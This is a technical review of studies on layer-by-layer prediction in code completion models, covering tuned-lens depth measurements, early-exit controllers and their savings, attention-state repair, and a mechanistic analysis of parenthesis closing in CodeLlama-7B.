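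The tokenizer complicates the comparison. Mekkes found that every language-defined element has its own token, whereas a name chosen by the programmer may be split into several. If `NewValue` becomes `New` and `Value`, it counts as two predictions, and the second is often easier because the start of the name is already in the context. The user-defined average therefore mixes the first tokens of names with later ones.

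Most of the language-defined tokens are operators and punctuation. Keywords make up 22% of language-defined tokens in the Java sample (9,317 of 42,357) and 11% in the Julia sample. Because the frequent operators and punctuation could skew the results, Mekkes also plotted the keywords separately. Their depths varied more than those of the whole group.

### A gap of about two layers

For each prediction, Mekkes recorded the earliest layer from which the correct token ranked first in every layer through the last. A poster for the same project, also called *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on User and Language Defined Elements*, explains that the first layer to rank the correct token highest is a poor indicator on its own, because the model is likely to switch between candidates while their probabilities are low. Mekkes's measure is the same as the stable agreement layer, but restricted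 to positions where the model's final prediction is correct, because the last layer must also be right.

The average layer was about 6 for language-defined tokens and 8 for user-defined ones, with a gap of about two layers in all six languages. So for the tokens PolyCoder gets right, the upper two-thirds of the network usually leave the top token unchanged. The larger PolyCoder's agreement rose steeply only after layer 25 of 32, but those curves probably come from reading single updates without a trained map. Individual keywords can also need many more layers than the average of 6, as in an experiment on a Llama model where a `for` needed all 32.

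Punctuation dominates the language-defined group, but Popescu's results are evidence that keywords also contribute to the gap. Popescu listed common code tokens for each language, leaving out standalone brackets and whitespace, and measured their depth in CodeParrot. In Java, the common tokens averaged layer 3.53 and the others 6.27, a gap of 2.7 layers in a model half as deep as PolyCoder. The gap was about one layer in C++ and smallest in Julia. So common tokens can have a clear advantage even without the brackets, although its size varies a good deal between languages.

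Neither experiment separates the role of a token from its frequency. A keyword such as `if` is much more common than almost any variable name, and Popescu chose the tokens because they were common. Mekkes partly addressed this by plotting some common names (`key`, `value`, `start` and `message`) beside `return`, `else`, `if` and `=`. The same pattern appeared, which suggests that the gap doesn't come only from rare names. A stronger test would pair keywords with names that occur equally often in PolyCoder's training data.

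### Why an early `=` is weak evidence for early exit

The assignment operator `=` emerged especially early. Mekkes suggests that a program might use the tuned lens to skip layers for such tokens while keeping high accuracy.

The measurement doesn't establish this, because each token's average includes only positions where that token came next. Suppose the translator at layer 3 put `=` on top at every position. Every `=` that the later layers also predicted would then have a depth of 3 or less. The wrong guesses elsewhere wouldn't affect the average for `=`, but a program that stopped at layer 3 would output `=` at every position. An engineer would also need to know how often an early `=` is still the top prediction at the last layer. Mekkes suggests nearly the same question for future work, asking how early and with what certainty one can identify such a token.

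Kuo's results show that an early prediction can be badly wrong. In CodeGPT, some wrong final predictions already ranked first at the first layer, and their average probability in the final output was 0.69. The closing brace `}` tops Kuo's list of tokens involved in such errors in Java, C++, Go and Kotlin. In Julia, which closes blocks with a word, the top token is `end`. The preceding code often doesn't show whether the programmer will close a block or write another statement.

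The tuned lens may also contribute to early `=` predictions, since common tokens tend to dominate its early readings. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes a control for this, which trains new translators while changing how often common tokens update them. If `=` appeared just as early in PolyCoder with such translators, that would be stronger evidence that the model really predicts it early.

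### Failed predictions and unfamiliar languages

Mekkes's averages leave out every token for which PolyCoder's final prediction is wrong. These tokens have no depth under the definition, because a wrong prediction at the last layer rules out every earlier layer. Mekkes also points out that nobody can know whether more layers would eventually have produced the right token, or how many it would have taken.

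Leaving out the tokens the model gets wrong probably makes names look easier than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 90 of 100 keywords right at an average depth of 6 and 60 of 100 names right at an average depth of 8, a gap of two layers. If each failure counted as layer 25, one past the end of the network, the averages would become 7.9 and 14.8, a gap of almost seven layers. Layer 25 is an arbitrary penalty, but any penalty for failure would widen the gap as long as the model fails more often on names.

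The same omission matters for Julia and Kotlin, which were not in PolyCoder's training data. Mekkes found surprisingly early correct predictions in both, despite a higher failure rate, and suggests that some characteristics of code may transfer well between languages. This is plausible, especially for Java and Kotlin, which share much of their syntax. But a model working in an unfamiliar language might also fail on the hard tokens and succeed mainly on the easy ones. The average layer at which correct predictions appear could then stay low, or even fall, while overall performance got worse.

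Measuring agreement would avoid this problem, because a wrong final token also appears at some layer. Kuo did this for CodeGPT and found that 50% to 60% of wrong final predictions became the top prediction only at layer 12, the last layer. Correct predictions mostly settled between layers 6 and 8. If PolyCoder behaves similarly, its average agreement depth over all tokens is well above 6 or 8. This matters for early exit because there is no way to know in advance which predictions will be correct.

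Kuo's figures are also a reason to be cautious about generalising from PolyCoder. Layers 6 to 8 are half to two-thirds of the way up CodeGPT, whereas Mekkes's averages are a quarter to a third of the way up PolyCoder. The models differ in size, training and number of layers, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

### First hits in CodeGen-350M

Keeler used CodeGen-350M-multi, which has 20 layers. The files came from The Stack, again without comments, and each prediction had at least 512 tokens of context.

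| Language | Average depth of first correct prediction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C++ | 5.97 | 90.23% |
| Go | 5.67 | 91.96% |
| Java | 6.10 | 92.08% |
| Julia | 5.51 | 85.96% |
| Kotlin | 5.82 | 85.92% |
| Python | 5.91 | 89.45% |

Julia and Kotlin have the lowest accuracy, which is consistent with their absence from the code stage of CodeGen's training. The model may still have been trained on both languages earlier, in the GitHub portion of the Pile, so it is less clear here than in Mekkes's experiment that they were unfamiliar.

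The accuracies are surprisingly high compared with CodeGPT's, which range from 58% to 69% in the same six languages. CodeGen-350M is larger and trained on far more code, and Kuo left out easy tokens such as newlines, commas and parentheses. But Keeler also left out very common tokens, so it isn't obvious why the figures differ by more than 20 percentage points. One possibility is that Keeler's token accuracy counts a hit at any layer as correct. The thesis defines it as correct predictions of a token divided by its occurrences, which doesn't rule this out.

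The model most often first predicted the correct token at layers 1, 5, 8, 13 and 14. The pattern varied by language, and Java, Kotlin and Julia differed noticeably at layers 5 and 8. For some Java tokens the depth was very regular. The model always first predicted `s` correctly at the lowest layer, and `Column` somewhere in layers 12 to 14. Predictions that were first correct near the bottom layer were more likely to be correct in the final output than those first correct at layer 12 or above.

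### How the definitions shift the averages

Keeler measures depth as the first layer where the right token ranks first, even if it drops in later layers. If the token ranks first at layers 3 and 4 and again from layer 10 to the end, Keeler's depth is 3 and Mekkes's is 10. If it drops from first place at the last layer, Keeler's depth is still 3, but Mekkes's rule excludes the prediction.

On the same correct predictions, then, Mekkes's average can't be lower than Keeler's. The published averages are close (about 6 and 8 of 24 layers, against 5.5 to 6.1 of 20), but they don't show that the models reach their predictions equally early, because Keeler's average would probably rise under Mekkes's rule. Neither thesis reports averages under both rules for the same model.

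Failures may affect Keeler's averages in the opposite way from Mekkes's. For each token, Keeler adds up the layers of the first correct predictions and divides by the token's total number of occurrences. Taken literally, an occurrence that is never correct adds nothing to the sum but still increases the divisor. The average for token $t$ is then

$$D_t=h_t\,m_t$$

where $h_t$ is the share of occurrences with a hit at some layer and $m_t$ is the average depth of those hits. More failures would make a token look earlier. Julia has the lowest average depth in the table, but dividing it by the language's accuracy, as a rough correction, raises it from 5.5 to 6.4. The same correction moves Kotlin from 5.8 to 6.8, which would make it the latest of the six.

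Keeler's thesis reports a weak correlation between depth and accuracy, around 0.3 to 0.4, so depth would account for only about 9% to 16% of the variation. The values have no minus sign, which implies that tokens with later first hits are slightly more accurate. One would expect the opposite if easy tokens come early. But if $D_t$ contains the hit rate $h_t$, a token's depth rises automatically with its accuracy, and some positive correlation follows from the formula alone, which could explain the sign.

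The correlation may not hold in every language. Keeler's poster on the project, *An Investigation of the Relationship Between the Average Depth of First Correct*, gives correlations of 0.0 for Java and "4.5 and 3.7" for Julia. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the Julia values are presumably 0.45 and 0.37. The difference between the languages would make sense if failures caused the correlation, since CodeGen fails less often in Java.

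Keeler also removed tokens that occurred fewer than 10 or more than 10,000 times, to reduce noise and focus on more interesting tokens. Removing very common tokens probably raises the average layer, because they tend to be predicted in early layers, while removing rare tokens, which are often hard, probably lowers it. The net effect is unknown and depends on sample size, because more tokens exceed the upper limit in a larger sample. The filter could have removed tokens like Mekkes's early `=`.

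### The dips at layers 7 and 12

CodeGen's accuracy generally rises with depth, but Keeler found drops at layers 7, 12 and 20. The first two drops come just before layers with many first hits, and Keeler suggests this might reflect a learning process between the layers.

The jump in accuracy where first hits peak is partly arithmetic, because first hits at layer 8 count directly toward the change in accuracy from layer 7 to layer 8. The coincidence is therefore not separate evidence of anything happening in the model.

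The drops are more informative, since some predictions must have changed from the right token to a wrong one at those layers. But each layer has its own translator, and a slightly worse one at layer 7 would produce the same drop, followed by a recovery at layer 8. Finding the dip in several languages doesn't rule this out if Keeler used the same lens for all of them.

Retraining the translators on a different sample of code would help distinguish the explanations, as would applying layer 6's translator to layer 7. Belrose and colleagues found that translators usually work on nearby layers with only a modest loss, so layer 6's translator might even do better than layer 7's own if the latter is poor. A dip that persisted in both tests would be more likely to come from the model.

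### Would CodeGen be better with one layer fewer?

Keeler concludes from the drop at layer 20 that CodeGen would seem to perform better with one fewer layer. This would be striking, because training optimises the last layer's output and should have reduced that layer's update if it did more harm than good.

A small drop in accuracy is possible. Training raises the average probability of the correct token, but that token can still stop being the top prediction at some positions. Keeler also tested the model on code without comments, unlike the code it was trained on. Still, in *Darkness Visible*'s twelve-layer model, accuracy under the tuned lens rose at every layer, including the last.

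Keeler's layer numbers are doubtful because they seem to be counted inconsistently. The thesis describes peaks at layers 1 and 5 but then discusses tokens first predicted at "layers 0 and 4", which are probably the same layers counted from zero. The poster gives the C++ token `APS` an average depth of 19.04, which must come from a scale that reaches 20, because numbering the 20 layers from zero would end at 19.

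It is easy to miscount by one layer with these tools. *Last layer hidden state*, a question on the Hugging Face forum, notes that the company's software returns 13 vectors for the 12-layer GPT-2, because the first is the embedding. A 20-layer model would give 21. According to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, a translator replaces the last $m$ of $n$ layers and reads the residual stream at layer $n-m$. With $n=20$ and $m$ running from 1 to 20, there are 20 translated readings, from the embedding to layer 19. The twenty-first is the model's real output, which needs no translator. If Keeler's "layer 20" is the twentieth translated reading, it shows layer 19, and the drop can't support any conclusion about the last layer.

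Applying the translators one layer too high would create a different error, because each would receive the output of the layer above the one it was trained on. Belrose and colleagues found that such a mismatch does less harm when the covariance of the vectors is more similar between the two layers (a Spearman correlation of −0.78). They also found that this covariance often changes sharply at the last layer. The mistake might therefore do little damage through most of the network and then cause a visible drop at layer 20.

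Normalisation could also cause trouble. In the same forum question, the poster asks whether GPT-2's last vector comes from before or after the final normalisation, and the thread has no answer. If Keeler's software returned an already normalised vector and the readout normalised it again, the learned weight on each coordinate would apply twice. A coordinate with weight 2 would then count roughly four times as much as one with weight 1, instead of twice as much, which could change the top token.

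To settle much of this, one could run CodeGen without a lens and compare its top token at each position with the token recorded for layer 20. The two must match everywhere because layer 20 is the last layer, so its prediction is the model's output. Even a few mismatches would point to an error in the reading. If all the tokens matched, the next step would be to count the positions in new files where only one of layers 19 and 20 is right, and to repeat the count with retrained translators.

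A genuine drop would support replacing the last layer with a trained affine map, but not simply deleting it. The reading at layer 19 goes through a translator, and without it the sharp change before the output could make the predictions much worse. For vectors of length $d$, an affine map has about $d^2$ weights, compared with roughly $12d^2$ in a standard layer, so the replacement would reduce the layer's computation but not eliminate it.

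### Idle attention heads

All four Delft students also looked for an explanation in the attention heads. A null head is one that puts an unusually large share of its attention on the first token of the input. Following earlier work on GPT-2, this is usually interpreted as a sign that the head is inactive because there is nothing relevant for it to attend to.

| Thesis | Rule for null attention | Where it is most common | Difference between token types |
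| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mekkes | Head in the top 5% by weight on the first token | Later layers | Two to three times as common for `start` as for `else` |
| Keeler | Head with more than 70% or 80% of its attention there | Layer 12 upwards | No comparison reported |
| Popescu | Head with at least half its attention there | Layers 10 and 11 of 12 | Similar for common and uncommon code |
| Kuo | Share of positions that put at least 90% there | Deeper layers | Similar across categories |

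The four students used different rules, but all found more null attention in the upper layers. Only Mekkes found a clear difference between language-defined and user-defined tokens, and that comparison used one token of each kind, with 60 examples of each in Java and 60 in Go.

Mekkes's rule also limits what we can learn from the counts. The cut-off came from a set of about 46,000 heads, which matches the total for 60 examples of two tokens each in a model with 24 layers of 16 heads. If the counts used these same heads, the rule fixed the overall share of null heads at about 5% in advance, and the results could only show how those heads were distributed. No head in the set put more than 15% of its attention on the first token, so a null head under Mekkes's rule would be far from null under Popescu's.

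The null heads are also in the wrong layers to explain why language-defined tokens settle at layer 6 on average and user-defined ones at layer 8. Mekkes found none in the early layers for either `else` or `start`. Mekkes acknowledges that null heads are only a partial explanation and infers that the early heads must be better at handling language-defined tokens. But this inference is based on the gap between the two token types, so it can't also explain that gap.

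Null heads may become more common after the prediction has settled, when attention has less left to contribute. Keeler concludes that counting them added nothing to what earlier work had found, and that the count doesn't measure where the rest of the attention goes. Testing whether they matter would require changing them, for example by setting the output of the supposedly idle heads to zero and checking whether `start` becomes correct at a different layer.

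## How many layers a Java completion model needs

The Delft students used a lens trained to imitate the model's final output. Sun and colleagues instead trained a prediction head for each middle layer on the actual next token, in work they presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2024. They estimated how many of GPT-2's 12 layers each Java token requires, then built a controller to skip the rest. They estimated that always exiting at the right layer could save about 80% of the computation. On the same model and language, the controller skipped 7.5% of the layers at its most cautious reported setting.

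### Heads on a frozen model

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 764,985 Java functions from GitHub and tested it on another 84,998. They give the model's size as 224 million parameters in one place and 124 million in another. The larger figure is probably a mistake, since the standard 12-layer GPT-2 has 124 million parameters.

Each of the 11 layers below the top has its own linear head. Sun and colleagues trained these heads jointly with a summed loss while keeping the fine-tuned model frozen. Summing the losses makes little difference compared with training each head separately, since the heads share no trainable weights. The results therefore describe a normally trained completion model, whose early layers were not trained to predict early.

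For each token in the test files, they recorded the shallowest layer whose head predicted it correctly.

| Shallowest correct layer | 1 | 2–5 | 6–11 | 12 | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tokens | 54.4% | 9.0% | 19.2% | 0.9% | 14.5% |

The shares add up to 98.0%, and the paper doesn't explain the missing two points. The 80% comes from the paper's average of 2.5 layers per token. The table gives ranges instead of single layers, so readers can only roughly check that average, and the result depends on how they count the tokens that no layer predicts correctly.

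| Treatment of tokens with no correct layer | Possible average |
| --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| Count them as 0 layers | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Count them as 12 layers | 3.8 to 5.1 |

If Sun and colleagues left these tokens out, the average could be 2.5 layers only if nearly all the tokens in the two middle groups were at the bottom of their ranges. The average is easier to explain if they counted these tokens as needing zero layers. But a program that can't predict which tokens the model will get wrong would run all 12 layers on them. That would raise the average by 1.7 layers, to about 4.2, and reduce the ideal saving from 80% to about 65%.

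### Twelve attempts at one token

Sun and colleagues treat the shallowest correct layer as the number of layers the model needs. They reason that deeper layers are more informative, so a correct prediction at a shallow layer means the model already has enough information. This would be safe if a correct top token never changed in deeper layers, but it does change in the eight-layer example from earlier, where the top tokens from layer 1 to layer 8 were `the`, `range`, `range`, `len`, `enumerate`, `range`, `range` and `range`.

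| Real next token | Layers "needed" | Full model correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `range` | 2 | Yes |
| `len` | 4 | No |
| `enumerate` | 5 | No |
| `items` | None correct | No |

The full model makes one prediction, `range`, while the counting rule accepts any of the four tokens predicted across the layers. A 12-layer model can therefore have up to 12 predictions counted. Each extra change in the prediction can turn a failure into a success, but not the reverse. A program would need the correct answer in advance to know to exit at layer 5 with `enumerate`, which would make the model unnecessary.

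It isn't clear how much this matters for the Java model, because the table doesn't show how often the last layer is correct. The paper's introduction describes the 14.5% as tokens that GPT-2 gets wrong after running all 12 layers. Under the counting rule, though, they are the tokens that every layer gets wrong. The last layer is therefore correct on at most 85.5% of tokens, and the figure could be several points lower. In the 12-layer model of *Darkness Visible*, read with the tuned lens, the difference was 8 points.

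The 54.4% at layer 1 doesn't have this problem, since it is just the first head's accuracy. The 0.9% at layer 12 is harder to interpret. If a token is right at layer 3, wrong from layers 4 to 11 and right again at layer 12, it counts as needing three layers, even though the last layer corrected the prediction.

An ideal exit rule can avoid the repeated guesses by requiring agreement with the final layer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* tests such a rule on an eight-layer model that summarises news articles. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text the output reproduces in order, fell from 38.32 to 38.24. So an ideal rule can save many layers without relying on lucky guesses. However, this model was trained with a loss at every layer, so its early layers had learned to predict, unlike those of the frozen GPT-2.

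### The Stop and Exit Controller

In practice, a program has to decide whether to exit without seeing the real token or the final prediction. Sun and colleagues' controller makes this decision with a small classifier. After each layer:

1. The classifier takes the residual stream at the last position and gives probabilities for three actions: stop, exit and continue.
2. If stop is the most probable and exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, generation ends and the developer sees only the tokens produced so far.
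3. If exit is the most probable and exceeds a threshold $\beta$, that layer's head produces the token and the program skips the remaining layers.
4. In all other cases, the next layer runs.

The classifier is a single linear map, shared by all layers, with about 2,300 weights for GPT-2's 768-number vectors. Its input doesn't include the head's candidate token or confidence, so the program doesn't have to apply a head after every layer. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, a rule that checked the head's confidence after every layer used the fewest layers but sometimes increased the total number of operations.

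The training labels come from comparing the heads' predictions with the real token. A layer's label is exit if its own prediction is correct, stop if neither its prediction nor any deeper layer's is correct, and continue otherwise. If the real token in the eight-layer example is `enumerate`, layers 1 to 4 get the label continue, layer 5 gets exit, and layers 6 to 8 get stop. The classifier is therefore trained to exit at a layer whose prediction is correct, even if the final layer predicts a different token.

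During training, each layer's weight in the loss is proportional to its depth. In a 12-layer model, layer 12 counts 12 times as much as layer 1, even though layer 1 already predicts more than half the tokens correctly. Sun and colleagues chose this weighting to protect quality, but it may also make the classifier worse at identifying the exits that would save the most computation.

The controller was tested on Java and Python, using GPT-2 and the 20-layer CodeGen-350M. At a threshold of 0.9, the average precision was 0.944 for exit (the share of exit decisions made at layers with a correct prediction) and 0.812 for stop (the share of stop decisions made where no later layer would be correct).

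These numbers may not reflect how often the controller is right in use. For this test, the program recorded the decisions at every layer without carrying them out. If the classifier wrongly chose to exit at layer 2 and then rightly chose to exit at layers 3 to 11, the test would count nine correct decisions and one error. In use, the program would exit at layer 2 and emit the wrong token.

### From an 80% saving to 7.5%

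Sun and colleagues report the thresholds that gave the greatest speed within each of several limits on quality loss. The results below are for GPT-2 on Java with both actions enabled.

| Setting | Layers per token | Speed | Tokens per completion | ROUGE-L | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 12.0 | 1.00× | 9.1 | 0.732 | 46.7% |
| Cautious | 11.1 | 1.11× | 8.6 | 0.725 | 47.0% |
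| Middle | 9.0 | 1.42× | 7.8 | 0.674 | 47.2% |
| Aggressive | 8.2 | 1.71× | 6.8 | 0.611 | 44.9% |

Averaged over both models and both languages, the cautious setting skipped 1.7 of 16 layers, sped up generation by 11.2% and lowered ROUGE-L by 1.1%. One model has 12 layers and the other has 20, which gives the average of 16.

The 71% speed-up in the aggressive setting is measured in time per completion, so shorter completions count as faster. At these thresholds, exit alone made GPT-2 29% faster, and stop alone made it 31% faster. About half the gain therefore comes from generating less code.

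Much of the gap between the ideal and actual savings comes from the high exit threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, exit had a precision of 0.959 but a recall of only 0.269, so the classifier recognised about a quarter of the opportunities to exit. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also let through more wrong tokens. Because each wrong token becomes part of the context for the next token, a few bad exits can spoil a whole line.

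Skipping layers also reduces running time less than proportionally. With early exit alone and looser thresholds, CodeGen used 14.5 of its 20 layers on Java. It ran 11% faster, whereas it would have run 38% faster if time were proportional to layers. Sun and colleagues don't break down the difference, but some of it is probably time spent filling in the attention states that an early exit leaves out.

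It's also doubtful that newer models offer the same ideal saving. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an exit rule that used precomputed similarities between each layer's output scores and the final ones. With at most a 5% accuracy loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69% of its computation and Llama3-8B only 0.18%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 80%, because they used the models' own unembedding instead of trained heads. Their rule also compares the scores of all tokens, which is stricter than requiring only the right top token.

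### Missing attention states

At every layer, attention computes two vectors for each position, called a key and a value (separate from the keys and values in the feed-forward sublayers). The program stores them because every later token needs them. If a token exits at layer 3, it has no keys or values at layers 4 to 12. When a later token runs to layer 8, the earlier token's keys and values are missing at layers 4 to 8.

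Sun and colleagues fill this gap by state copying. They use the vector at the exit layer as the input to every skipped layer, and each layer's own matrices turn it into a key and a value. The program still skips most of the work in those layers, including the feed-forward sublayers. But the stored states are approximations, because the skipped layers never updated the vector.

State copying worked well in the news summariser, whose 1.53-layer result already included it and showed almost no loss of quality. Copying the finished keys and values from the exit layer instead reduced ROUGE-L from 38.32 to 23.02, because each layer has its own matrices for reading the stream and keys made by one layer don't fit the queries of another. A separate encoder, which GPT-2 lacks, also gave the summariser some protection. It processes the article in full, and every decoder layer can use its output, however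 early the previous tokens exited.

Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare state copying with three alternatives.

| Remedy | Treatment of the missing states | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State copying | Approximate them from the exit layer's vector | Extra computation and some error |
| Recomputation | Run the skipped layers when a later token needs them | Little saving on long outputs |
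| Masking | Later tokens ignore the position at those layers | Loss of context |
| Decreasing exit depth | No token may run deeper than the one before it | Hard tokens late in the output can't use the full model |

They estimated that ideal exits could make a small Llama model 3.3 times as fast on mathematics problems, with a 6% drop in accuracy, assuming that exit decisions and repairs to the stored states take no time. They describe the speed-up in real runs with the existing remedies as marginal.

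When a token exits early, Shen and Zou's solution sends it through 4-bit copies of the remaining layers, which are faster and fill in the missing states. On the HumanEval programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ran 1.77 times as fast, and its score fell from 57.3 to 55.5. The model used an average of only 2.16 of its 32 full-precision layers, but tokens still passed through 4-bit copies of the rest, so this doesn't mean two layers are enough to write code.

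Other researchers avoid or postpone the repair. The method in *FlexEE* (2026) doesn't update the later layers' stored states after an exit, so the program doesn't have to load those layers. In *GREEN-CODE*, Ilager, Briem and Brandic (2025) fine-tune whole models for early exit on Java and Python, but they ran their main experiments without stored states because of the incompatibility. Their reported energy savings of 23% to 50% are therefore relative to a baseline that also recomputes the context for every new token, which a practical completion tool would avoid.

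### Errors visible before the last layer

Sun and colleagues based the stop action on a second experiment. They took tokens that every layer had predicted wrongly, let GPT-2 continue from its mistake, and asked two PhD students with Java experience to judge 383 of the resulting completions. The students accepted 4.2%, compared with 46.7% of completions from random points in the code.

The result is unsurprising because the students accepted only completions that matched the real code or achieved the same thing, and a completion with a wrong first token can rarely do either. If the random sample had the same 14.5% failure rate, wrong first tokens would account for only about a quarter of all the rejections, and the students must have accepted about 54% of the other completions.

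The stop classifier's precision is more informative about the model. For the Java GPT-2, stop is the correct label for 14.5% of tokens at layer 1 and for somewhat more at deeper layers. The classifier reaches a precision of around 0.8, so the residual stream must contain information about coming errors. Because the classifier is linear, that information must be fairly accessible.

It's less clear how early the information appears. Sun and colleagues note that models with only the stop action use nearly all their layers on average, and conclude that precise stopping decisions need more computation. But that average includes the tokens generated before a stop, which use every layer. At the aggressive setting, GPT-2 averaged 11.5 layers on Java and stopped in 42.9% of completions, which works out to about one stop per 16 token predictions. To lower the average from 12 layers to 11.5, each stop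 would have to skip about eight layers, which puts the typical stop near layer 4. The number skipped would be smaller if the researchers averaged within each completion first. At the cautious setting, the average rounds to 12.0, so stops must have skipped fewer than five layers. Some errors therefore seem to be visible in the middle layers, but the more reliable warnings come later.

The classifier may be recognising difficult positions instead of particular mistakes. For example, almost any model will have difficulty predicting which property the programmer wants after `settings.get`. A classifier that had only learned to flag such positions could achieve good precision without detecting anything about the model's current prediction. Training a similar classifier on the last few tokens of the code instead of the model's vectors would show how much of the precision comes from the position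 alone.

Such a classifier could run before the completion model. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) take this approach in JetBrains programming tools, using separate classifiers to decide when to request a completion and which suggestions to show.

The acceptance rates don't show whether stopping early helps developers. GPT-2's rate fell by 1.8 points at the aggressive setting, while CodeGen's rose from 39.8% to 46.2%. With 383 completions per group, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 7 points in either direction. An accepted fragment also counts the same as an accepted full line. The project's website, *stop exit controller*, lists accepted completions that the controller cut short, including one where GPT-2 produced only `m_` of `m_homeDirDrive = null;`.

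In another of these examples, CodeGen stopped after `graphics.`, when the real line was `graphics.setColor(aColor);`. The researchers say the rest would have been a guess because the prompt doesn't contain the name `setColor`. But the prompt begins with `public void setColor(Color aColor)`, which contains both the name and the argument. They don't show what CodeGen would have written next, so the controller may have cut off a correct line.

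## Closing parentheses in CodeLlama-7B

Trained heads and lenses show the depth at which a token appears, but not which parts of a layer produce it. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, looked for those parts in CodeLlama-7B, a code model from Meta with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They had it close the parentheses at the end of a line of Python, a task with a clear right answer. They number the layers from zero, so the last one is layer 31.

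### 168 prompts with one missing token

Each prompt has a comment that describes what the line should print, followed by the line without its last closing parentheses. Miller and colleagues found the comment necessary because, without it, the model could reasonably continue `print(str(1` with another digit.

| Missing | Prompts | Example | Next token | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 56 | `#print a list containing 2`, then `print(list(list(tuple([2]))` | `))` | 100% |
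| Three | 84 | `#print a string 12`, then `print(str(str(12` | `)))` | 76.2% |
| Four | 28 | `#print a set containing 123`, then `print(set(set(set(tuple([123])` | `))))` | 100% |

CodeLlama's tokenizer has a single token for `))`. Tokenizers of this kind start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most common adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Nested calls are so common in code that the tokenizer merges two closing parentheses early, and runs of three and four later. The model therefore has to predict the number of closing parentheses all at once.

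A model could also produce valid code by writing `)` twice, so a first guess of `)` isn't necessarily a syntax error. Miller and colleagues count that guess as wrong because CodeLlama used the single token every time they saw it complete a line correctly.

The low score for three closing parentheses comes from 20 failed prompts, all with nine to eleven opening parentheses in the line. Prompts that need four closing parentheses have at most eight opening ones, so the results don't show that closing three is harder than closing four. Miller and colleagues conjecture that long lines make it harder to count the opening and closing parentheses and take the difference.

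### When the right token reaches first place

Miller and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream after each layer and recorded three milestones for the correct token:

- the first layer where it is among the ten highest-ranked tokens
- the first layer where it ranks first
- the first layer from which it ranks first at every later layer too

With two parentheses missing, the median layers are 18, 25 and 25. With three or four missing, the correct token enters the top ten later and ranks first only in the final layers.

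Reaching the top ten at layer 18 is already a strong result, because CodeLlama's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, but `))` takes seven more layers to reach first place. Exiting at layer 25 would still require running 26 of the 32 layers, so even perfect exits would save less than a fifth of the computation on a typical prompt of the easiest kind.

CodeLlama-7B settles on closing parentheses surprisingly late for punctuation. In Mekkes's PolyCoder experiment, correct keywords, operators and brackets settled at about layer 6 of 24. But Mekkes used the tuned lens, and most of those tokens didn't require the model to count anything. Running the tuned lens on Miller and colleagues' prompts would show how much of the delay comes from the readout.

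The last two milestones correspond to first and stable agreement, but are defined by the correct token rather than the model's final prediction. The two are the same for all prompts with two or four parentheses. For three parentheses, the 20 failed prompts have no third milestone, like the failed predictions in Mekkes's experiment. The result for three could therefore depend on how the medians were calculated with these prompts. The result for four could not, because no prompts failed, and the correct token still reached first place in the final layers.

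Miller and colleagues conjecture that two parentheses are easier for the model to predict than three or four. Token frequency could also explain the difference. `))` is presumably much more common in code than `))))`, and a rarer token may need a larger increase in its logit to become the top prediction, even if the model computes the count equally early.

First agreement and stable agreement, the third milestone, both have a median of layer 25. In at least half of the 56 prompts, then, `))` held first place from layer 25 to the end. The token could still have lost first place and regained it in some prompts, because equal medians don't rule this out. For example, if three prompts had first agreement at layers 10, 25 and 25, and stable agreement at layers 25, 25 and 31, both medians would be 25, but the token would have lost first place and regained it in two of the three prompts.

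### Logit difference

A token's rank depends on every other token in the vocabulary, so it is hard to isolate any one sublayer's contribution to it. Miller and colleagues therefore also measured the logit difference, which is the correct token's score minus the score of one chosen rival. The rival always has one parenthesis too few: `)` for the answer `))`, `))` for `)))`, and `)))` for `))))`.

Here is an invented example for a single layer, with `))` as the correct token.

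| | Score of `))` | Score of `)` | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stream before the layer | 11.0 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Attention adds | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Feed-forward adds | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Stream after the layer | 14.5 | 12.8 | 1.7 |

The feed-forward sublayer raises the score of `))`, but it raises the score of `)` more, so it contributes −0.9 to the difference. Many sublayers raise the scores of all the parenthesis tokens together, which doesn't help the model choose between them. Using a difference excludes these shared increases, so a sublayer that added 5 to both scores would contribute nothing.

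Because the residual stream is a sum, the difference splits into one number per sublayer. Let $w=u_c-u_r$ be the correct token's unembedding column minus the rival's. If one treats the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling, the difference at the end of the network is proportional to

$$x^L\cdot w = x^0\cdot w+\sum_{l}\left(a^l\cdot w+f^l\cdot w\right)$$

where $x^0$ is the embedding, $a^l$ is the output of layer $l$'s attention sublayer and $f^l$ is its feed-forward update. The attention output is itself a sum over the layer's 32 heads, so each head also gets a number of its own.

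The measure includes only one alternative token, so it doesn't show whether some other token scores higher. If `)))` had a score of 15 in the example, it would be the top token, but the logit difference would still be positive, at 1.7.

### Sublayers that oppose each other

The difference turns positive earlier for two parentheses than for three or four, which fits the milestones. Most of the difference comes from a few late layers.

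| Missing | Layers that add most | Attention sublayers that add most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 27 and 30 | 30 and 27 |
| Three | 30 and 31 | 30 and 31 |
| Four | 31 and 26 | 31 and 30 |

Attention and feed-forward sublayers are both among the top five contributors in every group. Attention sublayers contribute at least as much as feed-forward sublayers overall, and their advantage is clearest for three and four parentheses. The largest negative contributions for two and three parentheses come from feed-forward sublayers.

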